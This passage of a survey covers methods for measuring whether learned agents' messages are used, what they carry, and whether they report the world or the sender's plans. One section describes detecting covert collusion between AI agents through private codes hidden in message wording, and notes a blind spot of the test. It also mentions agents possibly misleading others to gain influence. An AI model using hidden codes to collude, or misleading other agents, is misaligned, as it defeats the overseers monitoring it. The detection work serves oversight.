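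SC = Σ p(a, m) ln [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

Here m is an agent's message, a is the same agent's next act, and the probabilities are frequencies over many games. The result is the mutual information between message and act, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With two acts, it cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. The trained agents scored about 0.2 in the 2×2 games, compared with 0.001 for random messages. A plot of one pair's choices also showed an agent clearly signalling its next act.

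Next, Lowe and colleagues trained agents while replacing each message with a random symbol before it reached the partner. Speaker consistency hardly changed, even though the original messages could not affect the partner during or after training.

| Training condition | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before arrival | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
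| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The rewards did not differ either. In the 2×2 games the agents averaged 1.43 per round with normal messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones.

The effect occurs because the action and message outputs share layers. For the agent to choose well, the last hidden layer has to separate inputs that call for act 1 from those that call for act 2, because the action output can only draw a straight boundary through that layer's activations. The message output draws a straight boundary through the same activations. Even with random weights, it will probably split the inputs partly along the same line, so one symbol will go mostly with act 1. This explains why agents with an untrained message output scored nearly as high as the others, and why the effect largely vanished when a separate network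 produced the messages, although about a quarter of it remained in the 4×4 games.

The agents ignored messages that gave some information about their partner's next action. To find out why, Lowe and colleagues trained probes to predict that action, some from the agent's input and others from its last hidden layer. Withholding the partner's message did not significantly reduce the probes' accuracy. Both agents could see both payoff tables, so the message added little to what they could already work out.

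This failure is much less likely in a referential game, where the sender knows something that the receiver has no other way to learn. Lowe and colleagues expect it to be possible wherever acts and messages share layers, a common design, though they do not claim that it is frequent. They found the same pattern in repeated games whose players remembered the previous five rounds.

Inspecting the receiver's weights cannot confirm that it uses the messages. If all the weights on its message inputs are zero, it cannot be using them. But in these experiments the weights on the messages were about as large as those on the payoffs, even though the messages had almost no effect.

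### Causal influence of communication

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the one existing measure of listening, instantaneous coordination. It uses the same formula as speaker consistency but pairs the sender's message with the receiver's next action. Because it pools all games before calculating, it can miss a receiver that responds differently in different situations.

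Suppose the sender uses signal A to announce that it will do act 1 and signal B to announce that it will do act 2, and sends each signal half the time. The receiver does better by matching the sender's act in half of the games and by doing the opposite in the other half. In every game, the receiver responds correctly to the message with probability 0.9. The table gives the probability of each combination.

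| Message and receiver's act | Matching pays | Opposite pays | All games pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, act 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| A, act 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| B, act 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| B, act 2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Mutual information | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

Within each kind of game, knowing the message removes about half of the uncertainty about the receiver's act. In the pooled column, every combination of message and act is equally likely, so instantaneous coordination is zero even though the receiver's act depends strongly on the message in every game.

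The measure can also give a high score when the receiver isn't listening. Lowe and colleagues list a high score as sufficient evidence of listening, but the two cars that react to the same third car would score high even with the channel cut.

Their own measure, the causal influence of communication (CIC), avoids both errors by intervening within each game:

1. Draw a game and hold everything the two agents observe in it fixed.
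2. For each possible message m, read off the probability p(m) that the sender would send it in this game.
3. Put m into the receiver's input by hand and read off the probability p(a | m) of each act.
4. Multiply the two to get p(a, m), and add up over all messages to get p(a), the receiver's average behaviour in this game.
5. Compute the mutual information Σ p(a, m) ln [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ] for this game alone.
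6. Repeat for many games and average the results.

In the example above, step 5 gives 0.53 bits (0.37 nats) in every game, so the average is the same. If the message made no difference, p(a | m) would equal p(a), every logarithm would be zero, and so CIC would be zero.

The published values have a different floor.

| Game size | Symbols | Lowest CIC | Average CIC | Games within 2% of the lowest | Most that a message could reveal about the act |
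|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 89.3% | 0.693 |
| 4×4 | 6 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 97.9% | 1.386 |
| 8×8 | 10 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 99.9% | 2.079 |

The average of 1.408 nats cannot be mutual information, because a message can remove at most 0.693 nats of uncertainty about a choice between two acts. The lowest values are exactly ln 4, ln 6 and ln 10, where 4, 6 and 10 are the numbers of symbols. Lowe and colleagues do not explain this, but a constant of that size would appear if the calculation gave each of M messages the probability 1/M and then divided by it one time too many. They do say that messages with no effect give the minimum, so the figures make sense as distances from it. The average excess is then 0.022 nats in the 2×2 games, 0.005 in the 4×4 games and zero to three decimal places in the 8×8 games.

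Messages had almost no effect on the agents that received them, though they had some effect in the smallest games. If the 89.3% of games near the floor contributed nothing to the average excess, the remaining tenth would have an average excess of about 0.2 nats, which is a modest but real influence.

Because of step 2, CIC is zero if the sender always sends the same message in a given situation. In that case p(m) is 1 for that message and 0 for all others, so the receiver's average behaviour is just its response to that message. Even a perfect signalling system in Lewis's game would have a CIC of zero. This is unlikely to explain the results above, because the senders in the 2×2 games still chose quite randomly. Their messages had an entropy of 1.116 nats, compared with 1.386 for pure chance. With a consistent sender, however, the test needs different weights for the messages, such as how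 often the sender uses each one across all games. Equal weights would also work, but they might test the receiver on symbols that it has rarely or never received.

### Adding, silencing and scrambling the channel

Peters and colleagues describe speaker consistency and instantaneous coordination as fairly well established but less often used than measures of semantic properties. Many researchers rely on the success rate instead, comparing agents trained with a channel to agents trained without one. In a situated game, Lowe and colleagues regard a gain in reward as a strong sign of communication, but they say the lack of a gain proves nothing, since agents may coordinate just as well by learned habits. Lazaridou and Baroni are more cautious even about a gain, because a channel adds layers and weights to the agents, and this extra capacity may help them learn even if nothing useful passes through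 it.

*Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) gives a recent example of evidence from reward. In one of its games, four agents hunt two prey on a small grid and lose points whenever one attempts a catch alone. Under the heavier penalties, agents without a communication channel could not solve the task, while agents using the researchers' system, MARC, could. MARC also trains its networks to predict each agent's next observation, which might help even if the agents ignored the messages. CommNet, an older system without this training, also succeeded, so the training can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also plotted the messages from another task and found a distinct one for each agent at each time step, but this is evidence only of signalling.

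A better control leaves the channel in place and scrambles its messages throughout training, as Lowe and colleagues did. The agents then have the same number of weights in both conditions, and only the information in the messages differs.

A test that takes less compute is to silence the channel after the agents have been trained. Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, trained two agents who sent each other one-bit messages to reach two different goals on a 6×6 grid. One agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% of the time after a 1, but this doesn't show that it used the message. Both agents could see the whole grid, so the message and the move may both have depended on where the goals were. When the researchers set every message to 0, the success rate fell from 89.4% to 88.6% and the average number of steps rose from 4.39 to 4.43.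 They took this as confirmation that the agents actively used the messages. However, a gap of 0.8 points would need about 12,000 test episodes in each condition to reach two standard errors, and even a reliable gap of that size would mean that the agents could do almost as well without the messages.

Silencing can also exaggerate how much the receiver uses the messages. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, so a receiver may break down when its message input goes blank, even if the messages carried no useful information. Lowe and colleagues warn against the test for this reason, although their formal definition of positive listening compares the receiver's behaviour with its behaviour on a vector of zeros. A 0 was an ordinary message for Hill and colleagues' agents, but in many systems each symbol is a vector with a single 1, so the receiver has never seen a vector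 of zeros.

Experimenters can remove a message without giving the network an unfamiliar input. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), the agents' vocabulary includes a token for silence, so the experimenters can replace a message with it and still use only the agents' own code. They also try replacing the message with another token from the same sender. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues feed zeros to a network, but they first train it on that input to predict how the receiver behaves on average when messages do arrive, so the zeros represent an unknown message.

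Martinez, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models*, show how an uncorrected comparison with zeros can mislead. Their sender passes a vector to a receiver navigating grid worlds. They propose measuring the instantaneous causal effect, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the receiver's choices with a zero vector and its choices with the actual message. The highest scores came from a receiver trained on random messages, which did not help it. With the real sender, the score rose while the receiver was learning and fell once it had mastered the task. The score can therefore be high because the messages distract the receiver, or low because it has already learned what they convey.

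Scrambling at test time gives the receiver real messages from other examples instead of blank inputs. If nothing else changes, any drop in success must come from the change of message. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) also uses an intervention to test whether symbols have a causal effect, in a task designed for the purpose, and limits the result to that task.

The size of such a drop is harder to interpret. In the game where state 1 comes up 90% of the time, agents that have learned a perfect code succeed every time. If a tester now sends A or B at random, the receiver still acts on the signal and succeeds only 50% of the time. If the tester shuffles real messages between rounds, most of them are A anyway, and the receiver succeeds 82% of the time. Yet a receiver that never had a channel would succeed 90% of the time. Both kinds of scrambling show that the receiver uses the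 message, but they overstate how much the channel helps because they replace accurate messages with unreliable ones.

This affects how to read several recent results. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that performance fell significantly when random messages replaced those of trained agents. That is good evidence that the agents listened, but weaker evidence that communication contributed much to success. In *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), agents find paths through mazes and exchange their intended moves over four rounds before acting. Success dropped when the experimenters shuffled the messages among the agents without retraining them. The shuffling may also have given an agent a plan that made no sense from its position. Each shuffled message is familiar on its own, but may be as unfamiliar as a blank message when combined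 with what the receiver sees.

CIC is less exposed to these problems because it directly measures how the receiver's actions change, and uses only messages that the sender might have sent in that situation. It does not show whether the change helped, so the two kinds of test complement each other. The most informative experiment compares three conditions: normal messages, messages shuffled at test time, and agents trained from the start with a scrambled channel.

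### Rewarding influence

Jaques and colleagues used influence to train agents as well as to study them. Their agents gather apples in two games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which each agent gains in the short run by being selfish but all do better if everyone cooperates. At every step each agent sends one symbol, which all the others receive at the next step. For its message m, an agent earns

c = Σ_j D_KL[ p(a_j | m, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

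where a_j is the act of another agent j and s_j is what that agent observes. The second distribution is agent j's average behaviour over the messages that the sender could have sent. The reward is therefore large when this particular message moves the others far from what they would otherwise have done. With a single receiver, its average over the sender's messages is the one-step CIC.

The influence reward sped up learning in both games, and in Cleanup the best setting trained the message output on influence alone, with no reward for apples. The agents' messages also matched their own actions more consistently. Instantaneous coordination was almost absent in ordinary agents. In influence-trained agents, it was high only when measured at moments of average or above-average influence, which made up less than 10% of all time steps. A measure averaged over a whole episode could easily miss such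 infrequent listening.

An agent could presumably gain influence by misleading others. Jaques and colleagues argue that this will not happen through messages, because the receivers' actions are trained only on the reward from apples, so receivers can ignore messages that don't help them. They sampled 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds and found that agents that were influenced more also earned more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. These correlations are suggestive, but good training settings could raise both influence and earnings without one causing the other. Jaques and colleagues add that a sender that lies would lose influence over time because their agents meet repeatedly, and that this might not hold for agents that meet only once. Martinez and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt that receivers will ignore unhelpful messages.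 Their receiver also learned from task reward, yet it did not appear to ignore random messages, though the comparison with zeros may have inflated its score.

Eccles and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit in other games. In one, each of two agents sees a handwritten digit, the sender transmits one of 20 symbols, and the receiver must give the sum of the digits. Without communication, the agents can be right about 10% of the time. They ran each method 50 times and counted a run as good if its final success rate was above 20%. No run was good with either ordinary training or a reward for the sender's influence. They explain that, for a given receiver, the most influential message is the same whatever digit the sender sees, so the reward does not encourage the sender to send different messages for different digits.

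Giving the sender and the receiver separate incentives worked. The sender's training favoured messages that varied with its observations, and the receiver's favoured acts that differed from what it would do without the message. With the sender's incentive alone, 98% of runs were good, compared with 88% with the receiver's alone and 100% with both. The incentives help because each agent has something to learn from once the other starts using the channel, but they do not by themselves lead to a useful code. Eccles and colleagues note that most ways of making acts depend on messages are harmful. This is also a reason not to treat a high listening score as evidence of communication in agents trained to have one.

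Their second game was a more telling test. One agent can see treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but cannot reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search. In a typical successful run, when the first agent sent one particular symbol of the five available, the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. After 100 steps, the researchers took over the channel and sent this symbol continuously, wherever the treasure was. The second agent reached the rightmost tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when the researchers left the channel alone. A broken or confused receiver might also have changed its behavior, but it would be unlikely to head for the tunnel that the symbol usually indicated.

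### Comparing a message with its alternatives

Work since 2025 still measures influence but refines the comparison. *PIMAEX* (2025) applies Jaques and colleagues' counterfactual method to a new reward for agents that exchange discrete messages. *MUTE* (2026) estimates what each message contributes to the team, so that agents can learn to stop sending those that add little. Its estimator uses all the agents' messages together but leaves out the state of the world, on the assumption that the messages already reflect it. A version that also received the state generally needed more communication for similar results. This supports leaving out the state for MUTE's purpose, but the example with the reversed payoffs shows that a measure of listening cannot assume that doing so is safe.

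*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) proposes two measures of listening for agents whose probabilities a tester can only estimate from repeated replies. One of them, marginal listening, compares the receiver's acts after the actual message with its average acts over other messages the same sender could have sent from the same position. It measures the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the receiver chooses between two acts with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 after the actual message, and 0.5 each on average over the other messages, the distance is ½(0.4 + 0.4), or 0.4. Denamganaï prefers this distance to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if an act happens to appear in one small sample and not in the other.

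Small samples can also make a receiver's replies seem to depend on the message when the receiver ignores it. If a receiver picks between two acts at random, and a tester collects four replies to one message and four to another, the two sets will differ by 0.27 on average. Denamganaï therefore collects two sets of replies to the *same* message, measures how far apart they are, and subtracts this noise floor from the score.

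The second measure, paraphrase listening, replaces the message with one that has the same meaning in different words. This should change the receiver's actions if it responds to a private code in the wording. Some receivers may react to wording even without a code, so Denamganaï also gives the messages to a second copy of the receiver that lacks the private instructions, and subtracts its score. In simulated markets, the difference was 0.59 when two agents shared a code based on the first letter of each message, and close to zero in the three conditions without a code. By design, the test cannot detect a code carried by the choice of what to say, since a paraphrase leaves that unchanged.

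Even marginal listening can be low when the receiver understands the message. The agents in these markets were competitors, so a seller that understands a rival's announcement may not believe it.

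## Testing whether a message reports the world or the sender's plan

A rival seller's announcement might be about the state of the market or the price the seller is about to set. Tests of listening don't distinguish the two, because they measure only how much a message changes the receiver's actions. The difference matters when a message turns out to be wrong, because a false report of the world suggests that the sender misread its surroundings, while an announced move that never happens may only mean that the situation changed after the sender spoke.

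### Describing and directing

In Lewis's lantern code, two lanterns can be read as a report that the British are coming by sea, or as an instruction to Revere to prepare for an attack by sea. Lewis calls the first kind of signal indicative and the second imperative. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) quotes the criterion, under which a signal is indicative if only the receiver's plan is discretionary, imperative if only the sender's is, and neutral if both are or neither is. The lanterns are therefore indicative if the sexton just counts ships and Revere works out what to do, and imperative if the sexton works out the best defence and Revere obeys. The paper notes that this criterion gives every signal in a code the same status, and proposes treating the distinction as a matter of degree.

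In the basic signalling game, a message can be read equally well as a report about the world or about the sender's plan. Huttegger's *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (2007) argues that signals in this game refer to pairs of a state and an act, and that the game has too little structure for anything more specific. Franke's *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) likewise describes the meanings that evolve in such games as apparent hybrids of assertions and directives.

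Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that the most primitive signals are hybrids that both describe the world and direct action. Millikan explains the two functions with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag when the list is for shopping, but in the list when it is an inventory. A hen's food call has both functions, because she uses it to tell her chicks that there is food and that they should come and eat. The call leads directly to the behaviour, so the chicks need not infer what to do from a belief and a desire. A purely descriptive signal requires more machinery, since it is useful only to an animal that can combine it with a goal. On this view, small networks that map symbols directly to acts probably use hybrid signals too. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*,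 objects that once functional theories of content accept such hybrids, they imply that every representation is a hybrid, so the category would no longer distinguish some representations from others.

A sender can instruct the receiver, but it can also announce its own next act without telling anyone else what to do, as in "I am turning left." Millikan suggests that human intentions both direct a person's action and describe the person's future, so that the person can plan around it. Announcing an intention lets other people plan around it too. A tester therefore has to distinguish between the state of the world, the sender's next act and the receiver's next act.

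### Games in which the two come apart

Huttegger also has each player decide whether to deliberate, meaning to gather and process information before signalling or acting. In state 1, the pair gets a payoff of 1 only if the sender deliberates and the receiver does act 1 without deliberating. A hawk overhead is an example, because a squirrel that stops to think gets caught. In state 2, the pair gets 1 only if the sender signals without deliberating and the receiver deliberates before doing act 2. In all other cases the payoff is 0.

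Each player has 16 strategies, and the game has 54 equilibria in which neither player randomises. Only two are strict, and both combine a perfect code with the right division of labour. In both, the signal for state 1 is imperative and the signal for state 2 is indicative. Simulated populations always reached one of these two, each about half of the time. When Huttegger gave half the payoff for the right act with the roles reversed, the populations still reached each strict equilibrium in about 40% of runs. The remaining runs ended in one of four equilibria in which one player always deliberates and the other never does.

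*Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) reviews two objections. Kevin Zollman pointed out in 2011 that Huttegger's signals still carry perfect information about both the state and the act, whereas an indicative should carry perfect information only about the state and an imperative only about the act. Franke objected that linguists do not identify imperatives by finding out who deliberated.

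Zollman's model has two receivers who must act differently from each other. In state 1, receiver 1 should do act 1 and receiver 2 should do act 2, and in state 2 they should swap. The sender can send each receiver a different signal, and two kinds of code work perfectly.

| Code | State 1 | State 2 | What signal A settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | A to both | B to both | The state is 1, but one receiver does act 1 and the other act 2 |
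| Directive | A to receiver 1, B to receiver 2 | B to receiver 1, A to receiver 2 | Whoever gets it does act 1, but the state may be 1 or 2 |

A tester who looks at only one receiver cannot tell the two codes apart. Receiver 1 gets A in state 1 and responds with act 1 under both codes. The tester needs the second receiver to break the link between state and act.

Chen's game allows both kinds of signal in one code. The sender sees two features of the world and sends two symbols, while the receiver sees a third feature. The sender's first feature determines whether the receiver's observation matters. If it doesn't matter, the sender's second feature alone determines the right act. If it does, the right act depends on whether that second feature matches what the receiver sees. In about a third of the simulation runs that reached an optimal equilibrium, each symbol came to track one feature.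 Chen interprets the symbol for the first feature as a grammatical marker that distinguishes an instruction from a fact the receiver must combine with its own observation, but concedes that the marker could equally be another report about the world.

Huttegger's discussion of California ground squirrels shows how field observers can answer such questions. The squirrels usually give one call for hawks and another for predators on the ground. But they sometimes give the hawk call for a ground predator that is already close, and the ground call for a hawk that is still far away. These exceptions suggest that the calls depend on how fast the listeners must react. Without them, the kind of predator and the urgency would always go together, and observers could not have told which one determined the call.

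### Why ordinary training data cannot separate them

Suppose a warehouse robot sees which of two aisles, W = 0 or 1, holds a parcel. Its goal is either to fetch the parcel (G = 0) or to clean the other aisle (G = 1), so it enters aisle A = W xor G, which is W if G = 0 and 1 − W if G = 1. Before moving, the robot sends one bit to a second robot.

If the robot always fetches, its next move (A) matches the parcel's aisle (W) in every round. A message that encodes the aisle is then identical to one that encodes the move, and no amount of data from these rounds can distinguish them. The same problem arises if the robot always cleans, because A is then always the opposite of W. Since the symbols are arbitrary, a code for one is also a code for the other with the labels swapped.

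Now let G be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of W. If the message copies A, every combination of message and W has probability 1/4. The message is therefore independent of W, so it carries 0 bits about W and 1 bit about A. A message that copies W carries 1 bit about W and 0 bits about A.

Separating the plan from the world in only some rounds gives misleading numbers. If the robot cleans in only 10% of rounds, A equals W in the other 90%, and a message that copies the plan carries 0.53 bits of information about the parcel. A tester who measured only this information might mistake the message for a noisy report of the world.

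Referential games have the same weakness as the robot that always fetches. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) compares model speakers that aim to give the listener true beliefs with model speakers that aim to make the listener act well. In a Lewis game with one target, neither has any reason to prefer a false message or to choose one true message over another. In a game where the listener chose among three options with different rewards, the belief speaker's messages were always true, and the listener chose the best option 49.9% of the time. Only 33.0% of the action speaker's messages were true, because it exaggerated whatever mattered to the choice, but the listener chose the best option 77.2% of the time. With other sets of options, however, the average reward was lower with the action speaker (0.486) than with the belief speaker (0.539). A tester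 can therefore also change the listener's options and check whether an old message still helps it choose well.

### A procedure

Measuring what a message carries about W and about A separately is enough for a message that copies one of them exactly. Other messages require conditional mutual information, which is how much the message tells about one variable once another is known:

I(M; A | W) = Σ p(w) Σ p(m, a | w) log₂ [ p(m, a | w) / (p(m | w) p(a | w)) ]

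The inner sum runs over messages and acts within the rounds that share one value of W, and the outer sum averages over those values. If the message copies A, then among rounds with W = 0 the message and the act are both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time. The inner sum is 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or 1 bit, and the rounds with W = 1 give the same result. The table lists the results for four possible messages when W and G are independent and evenly split.

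| The message copies | Bits about W | Bits about A | Bits about W, given A | Bits about A, given W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel's aisle (W) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot's move (A) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The goal (G) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both W and A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both the separate figures for W and A and the conditional figures are needed, because a message that copies the goal would seem to carry no information if researchers checked only the former, and would seem to mix W and A if they computed only the latter. It is also easy to condition on the wrong variable. If researchers control for the goal by comparing rounds with the same G, W again determines A within those rounds. A copy of W and a copy of A then each carry 1 bit about both variables, as they did when the goal never varied.

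The full test has four steps:

1. Train or test the agents in situations where the sender's observation and its goal vary independently. It is better to do this from the start of training, because a sender that has only ever had one goal may respond to a new one erratically.
2. Record messages, observations, goals and acts, and compute the quantities in the table. Repeat the calculation with the messages shuffled within each group of matching rounds, since small samples give positive values by chance.
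3. Replay a single situation with the same observation and a different goal, and see whether the message changes. Then change the observation and the goal together so that the plan stays the same. Going from W = 0, G = 0 to W = 1, G = 1 leaves the robot heading for aisle 0, so a message about its move should not change.
4. Give the receiver a message that differs only in the part identified, and see whether its act changes in a task where that part matters. A second robot that needs the parcel should respond to W, and one that only has to avoid a collision should respond to A.

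The last step is necessary because shared layers can produce speaker consistency even when no agent reads the messages, and the first three steps could well fail to rule this out. Speaker consistency alone is also weak evidence of plans. In Lowe and colleagues' experiments, the agents' acts depended on the payoff tables, so a message that predicted the act could just as well have described the payoffs.

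### Later acts, memory and mixtures

Because a plan usually covers more than the next move, a tester can compare messages with the sender's acts several steps later. However, a message can predict those acts without expressing a plan. If one robot reports the parcel's aisle and the other drives there, the first may then have to go around the second. The message caused the detour by changing where the receiver went. A tester can remove this effect by replaying the episode with the receiver's moves fixed in advance.

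The opposite error is also possible. If the robot sends its plan, then meets a blocked aisle and goes elsewhere, an accurate statement of the plan can look false when compared with what happened. Ward (2026) argues that directive representations help explain how a system achieves a particular outcome under varying conditions. This suggests a way to tell a plan from a forecast of the next few movements. Experimenters could put obstacles on different routes to the same destination. A message about the destination should stay the same while the movements change.

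If the sender has memory, a message that reports something it saw earlier can look like a message about its plan. Suppose the robot saw the parcel ten steps ago and now faces a blank wall. Its message and its next turn both depend on what it saw then, so they vary together even among rounds in which its current observation is identical. A calculation that conditions only on the current observation would mistake this for a plan. The calculation therefore has to condition on everything the sender has seen, or the tester has to copy the same memory into each replay. The same problem arises when a tester summarises a complicated observation by one variable, such as the parcel's aisle, because the message and the next action may both depend on details the summary leaves out.

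A robot may also switch between reporting the world and reporting its plan. If it sends W in half of the rounds, chosen at random, and A in the other half, the message agrees with each of them 75% of the time and carries only 0.19 bits about either, so it looks like a noisy code. If the choice depends on something observable, such as whether the other robot is nearby, sorting the rounds by it would reveal two perfect codes of 1 bit each. A message of several symbols can also use one symbol for the world and another for the plan, in which case the experimenter has to make the swaps in step 4 symbol by symbol.

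### A sender with nothing to plan

Another approach is to build a task in which the sender cannot have a plan. In *Dreamer-CPC* (Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2026), the sender receives no reward and its only action is to do nothing, so its messages cannot carry information about which action it will take next.

In the first task, Observer, the sender sees which of 16 cells contains a reward. The receiver sees only its own position on the 4 × 4 grid, and gains 1 for digging in the correct cell and loses 0.01 for any other action. In the second task, CatchApple, the sender watches an object fall through eight rows, and the receiver has to be in the correct column when it lands. One row is hidden, and while the object is in that row, the sender sees the same "hidden" flag regardless of the object's column.

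Each agent has a world model, a network trained to predict its own observations and rewards from what it has experienced so far. The sender's messages come from the state of this model, so they can draw on its memory. No gradient passes between the agents, and the receiver's success never trains the sender. The messages improve because they help to predict observations. The table gives the receiver's total reward per episode, averaged over the middle half of ten runs.

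| Condition | Observer | CatchApple |
|---|---|---|
| Agents share their observations directly | 53.63 | 38.21 |
| Message of four symbols with five values each | 39.85 | 28.53 |
| Message of one symbol with 20 values | 19.72 | 20.47 |
| Earlier method using current observations only, better of two settings | 7.31 | 5.52 |
| Same world model, no messages | 0.48 | 5.93 |

With the best messages, the receiver's reward amounts to about 41 successful digs in 200 steps, compared with two or three without messages. In the catching task, it amounts to about 33 catches in 500 steps, compared with 11 without messages. The receiver could hardly have done this unless the messages carried information about where the reward was or where the object would land.

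The design rules out messages that announce the sender's own moves, but the messages could still be instructions. "The reward is in cell 7" and "dig in cell 7" have the same effect on a receiver that always wants the reward. The messages are more likely to be reports, because the receiver's actions did not shape them as the sender learned. A direct test would need a second receiver with a different job, such as staying away from the cell. A sender with no plans of its own could also pass on another agent's plans. The receiver sends messages too, and these feed into the sender's model, so the sender may be partly repeating the receiver's own position back to it. Takayama and colleagues did not analyse what the messages carry.

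### Plans that designers put into messages

In most work on sharing intentions, the designer decides that the message will contain a plan and measures whether the team does better. This can show that plans are useful to send, but not that agents would send them on their own. Showing that requires a test on messages whose content nobody specified.

Hill and colleagues compared the two approaches using agents that could see only two cells around them. In one version, the agents sent the learned one-bit messages. In the other, each agent encoded its observation and the last message it had received, simulated three steps ahead by drawing moves from its own policy, and compressed the simulated states into a message.

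| Messages | Success on 10 × 10 grid | Success on 15 × 15 grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One learned bit | 30.8% | 12.2% |
| Built from an imagined trajectory | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The gap is very large, but it does not isolate the effect of sending a plan. The imagined-trajectory message had eight symbols with eight possible values each, so it could hold 24 bits. Hill and colleagues also tried larger learned messages in the plain system, but only single symbols with two or three values ever passed 1% success, so more capacity evidently did not help. However, the imagined steps began from an encoding of the observation, so the imagined-trajectory message could also have reported what the sender saw. The experiment lacked a control that computed an equally long message from that encoding without the imagined steps.

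The way the agent chooses moves gives a further reason to doubt that these messages conveyed plans in the strict sense. The agent draws its real move and its first imagined move separately from the same probabilities. If it is equally likely to go left or right, the imagined move matches the real one only half of the time. Once the encoded state is known, the message carries no information about which move the agent drew, so I(M; A | state) is zero for the current move. The message can convey only what the agent tends to do in that state. Task reward trains the whole system, so no separate training signal makes the imagined states resemble the real future.

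The learned bit might have reported the sender's plan. Hill and colleagues suggested in advance that a 0 could come to mean "I am targeting the first goal", but they compared the messages only with the receiver's moves, not with the sender's destination. On a 6 × 6 grid with limited vision, fixing every message at 0 lowered success only from 31.89% to 30.26%, so the messages may have carried little information about a plan.

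A receiver can also infer an intention that the message does not contain. In *M2I2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025), each message is part of the sender's observation, weighted by importance, with the less useful numbers set to zero. During training, the receiver's network learns to reconstruct the state of the whole environment and to identify the actions that led from one state to the next. If this works as intended, the receiver has a better idea of what its teammates are doing, even though their messages only reported the world. Predicting the sender's moves from the receiver's activations therefore does not show that the message contained the plan.

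*Decentralized Master-Mind* comes closer to a real test because it includes a situation where the observations don't determine the plan. Two agents must swap ends of a narrow corridor that has one side cell where an agent can step aside. At one point either agent could go first, and the expert training examples contain both solutions. If each agent independently chooses "go" or "wait" with even odds, they collide a quarter of the time and both wait a quarter of the time.

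The paper proves that the smallest possible mismatch between agents that choose separately and the expert is the sum of two terms. The first is a conditional mutual information, the information about each agent's right move that only the other agents have. The second is the dependence that remains between the agents' moves even when every agent knows everything, which is 1 bit in the corridor. Reports about the world can reduce only the first term, because the observations do not determine who goes first. To reduce the second, the agents have to tell each other their choices. A fixed rule such as "blue goes first" would prevent collisions but would not reproduce the expert's even split.

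Each agent in this system keeps an intent, a set of scores for its five possible moves that starts out random. In each of four rounds, it sends its neighbours a learned feature vector added to an encoding of its current intent. It then reads their messages, draws a vote for one move, and shifts its intent a quarter of the way towards that vote. After the last round, it makes the move with the highest score. The intent an agent sends therefore leads directly to the move it makes, unlike the imagined trajectory of Hill and colleagues. In the corridor, 94.8% of joint moves were valid, and both solutions remained common. With twelve rounds, 99.9% were valid. In three systems whose agents drew their final moves separately, about 50% were valid.

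To find out which part of the message mattered, the researchers removed one part at a time from the messages of trained agents in mazes, leaving each agent's own intent intact. Removing the learned features lowered success only slightly, but removing the intent lowered it sharply, and more so in larger teams. In another condition, the agents kept sending their initial random intent while updating the real one privately. These messages had the usual form but carried no new information, and success was about as poor as when the intent was removed. This makes it unlikely that the receivers failed merely because part of their input was missing.

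The result shows that these receivers relied on up-to-date intents. It is weaker evidence that reports of the world are unnecessary, because each agent could already see its neighbours' positions, goals and recent moves. The learned features may also contain more than information about the world, since they come from the same layer as the votes. A team retrained without intents might have learned to put its plans into the features.

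The agents also needed help to use the part of the message reserved for plans. Throughout training, the researchers replaced at least 80% of the agents' votes with the expert's move, so that the intents their neighbours received were mostly correct. They also biased the initial intents towards that move equally often. When they phased out this help early in training, the agents still exchanged intents in every round, but only 50.1% of their joint moves in the corridor were valid, no better than if each agent had guessed separately.

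## Testing whether messages stand for concepts

A message can carry information about an input without standing for a concept that people would recognise. If a sender shown a photograph of a dog sends symbol 12, the symbol might stand for dogs, for furry things or for pictures with a dark patch in one corner. Any of these could help the receiver pick the right photograph, but only the first two are concepts in the ordinary sense. To find out what the symbol stands for, researchers examine the inputs for which the sender uses the same message. They also compare the two agents' latent representations with each other and with the input.

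### Sorting objects by symbol

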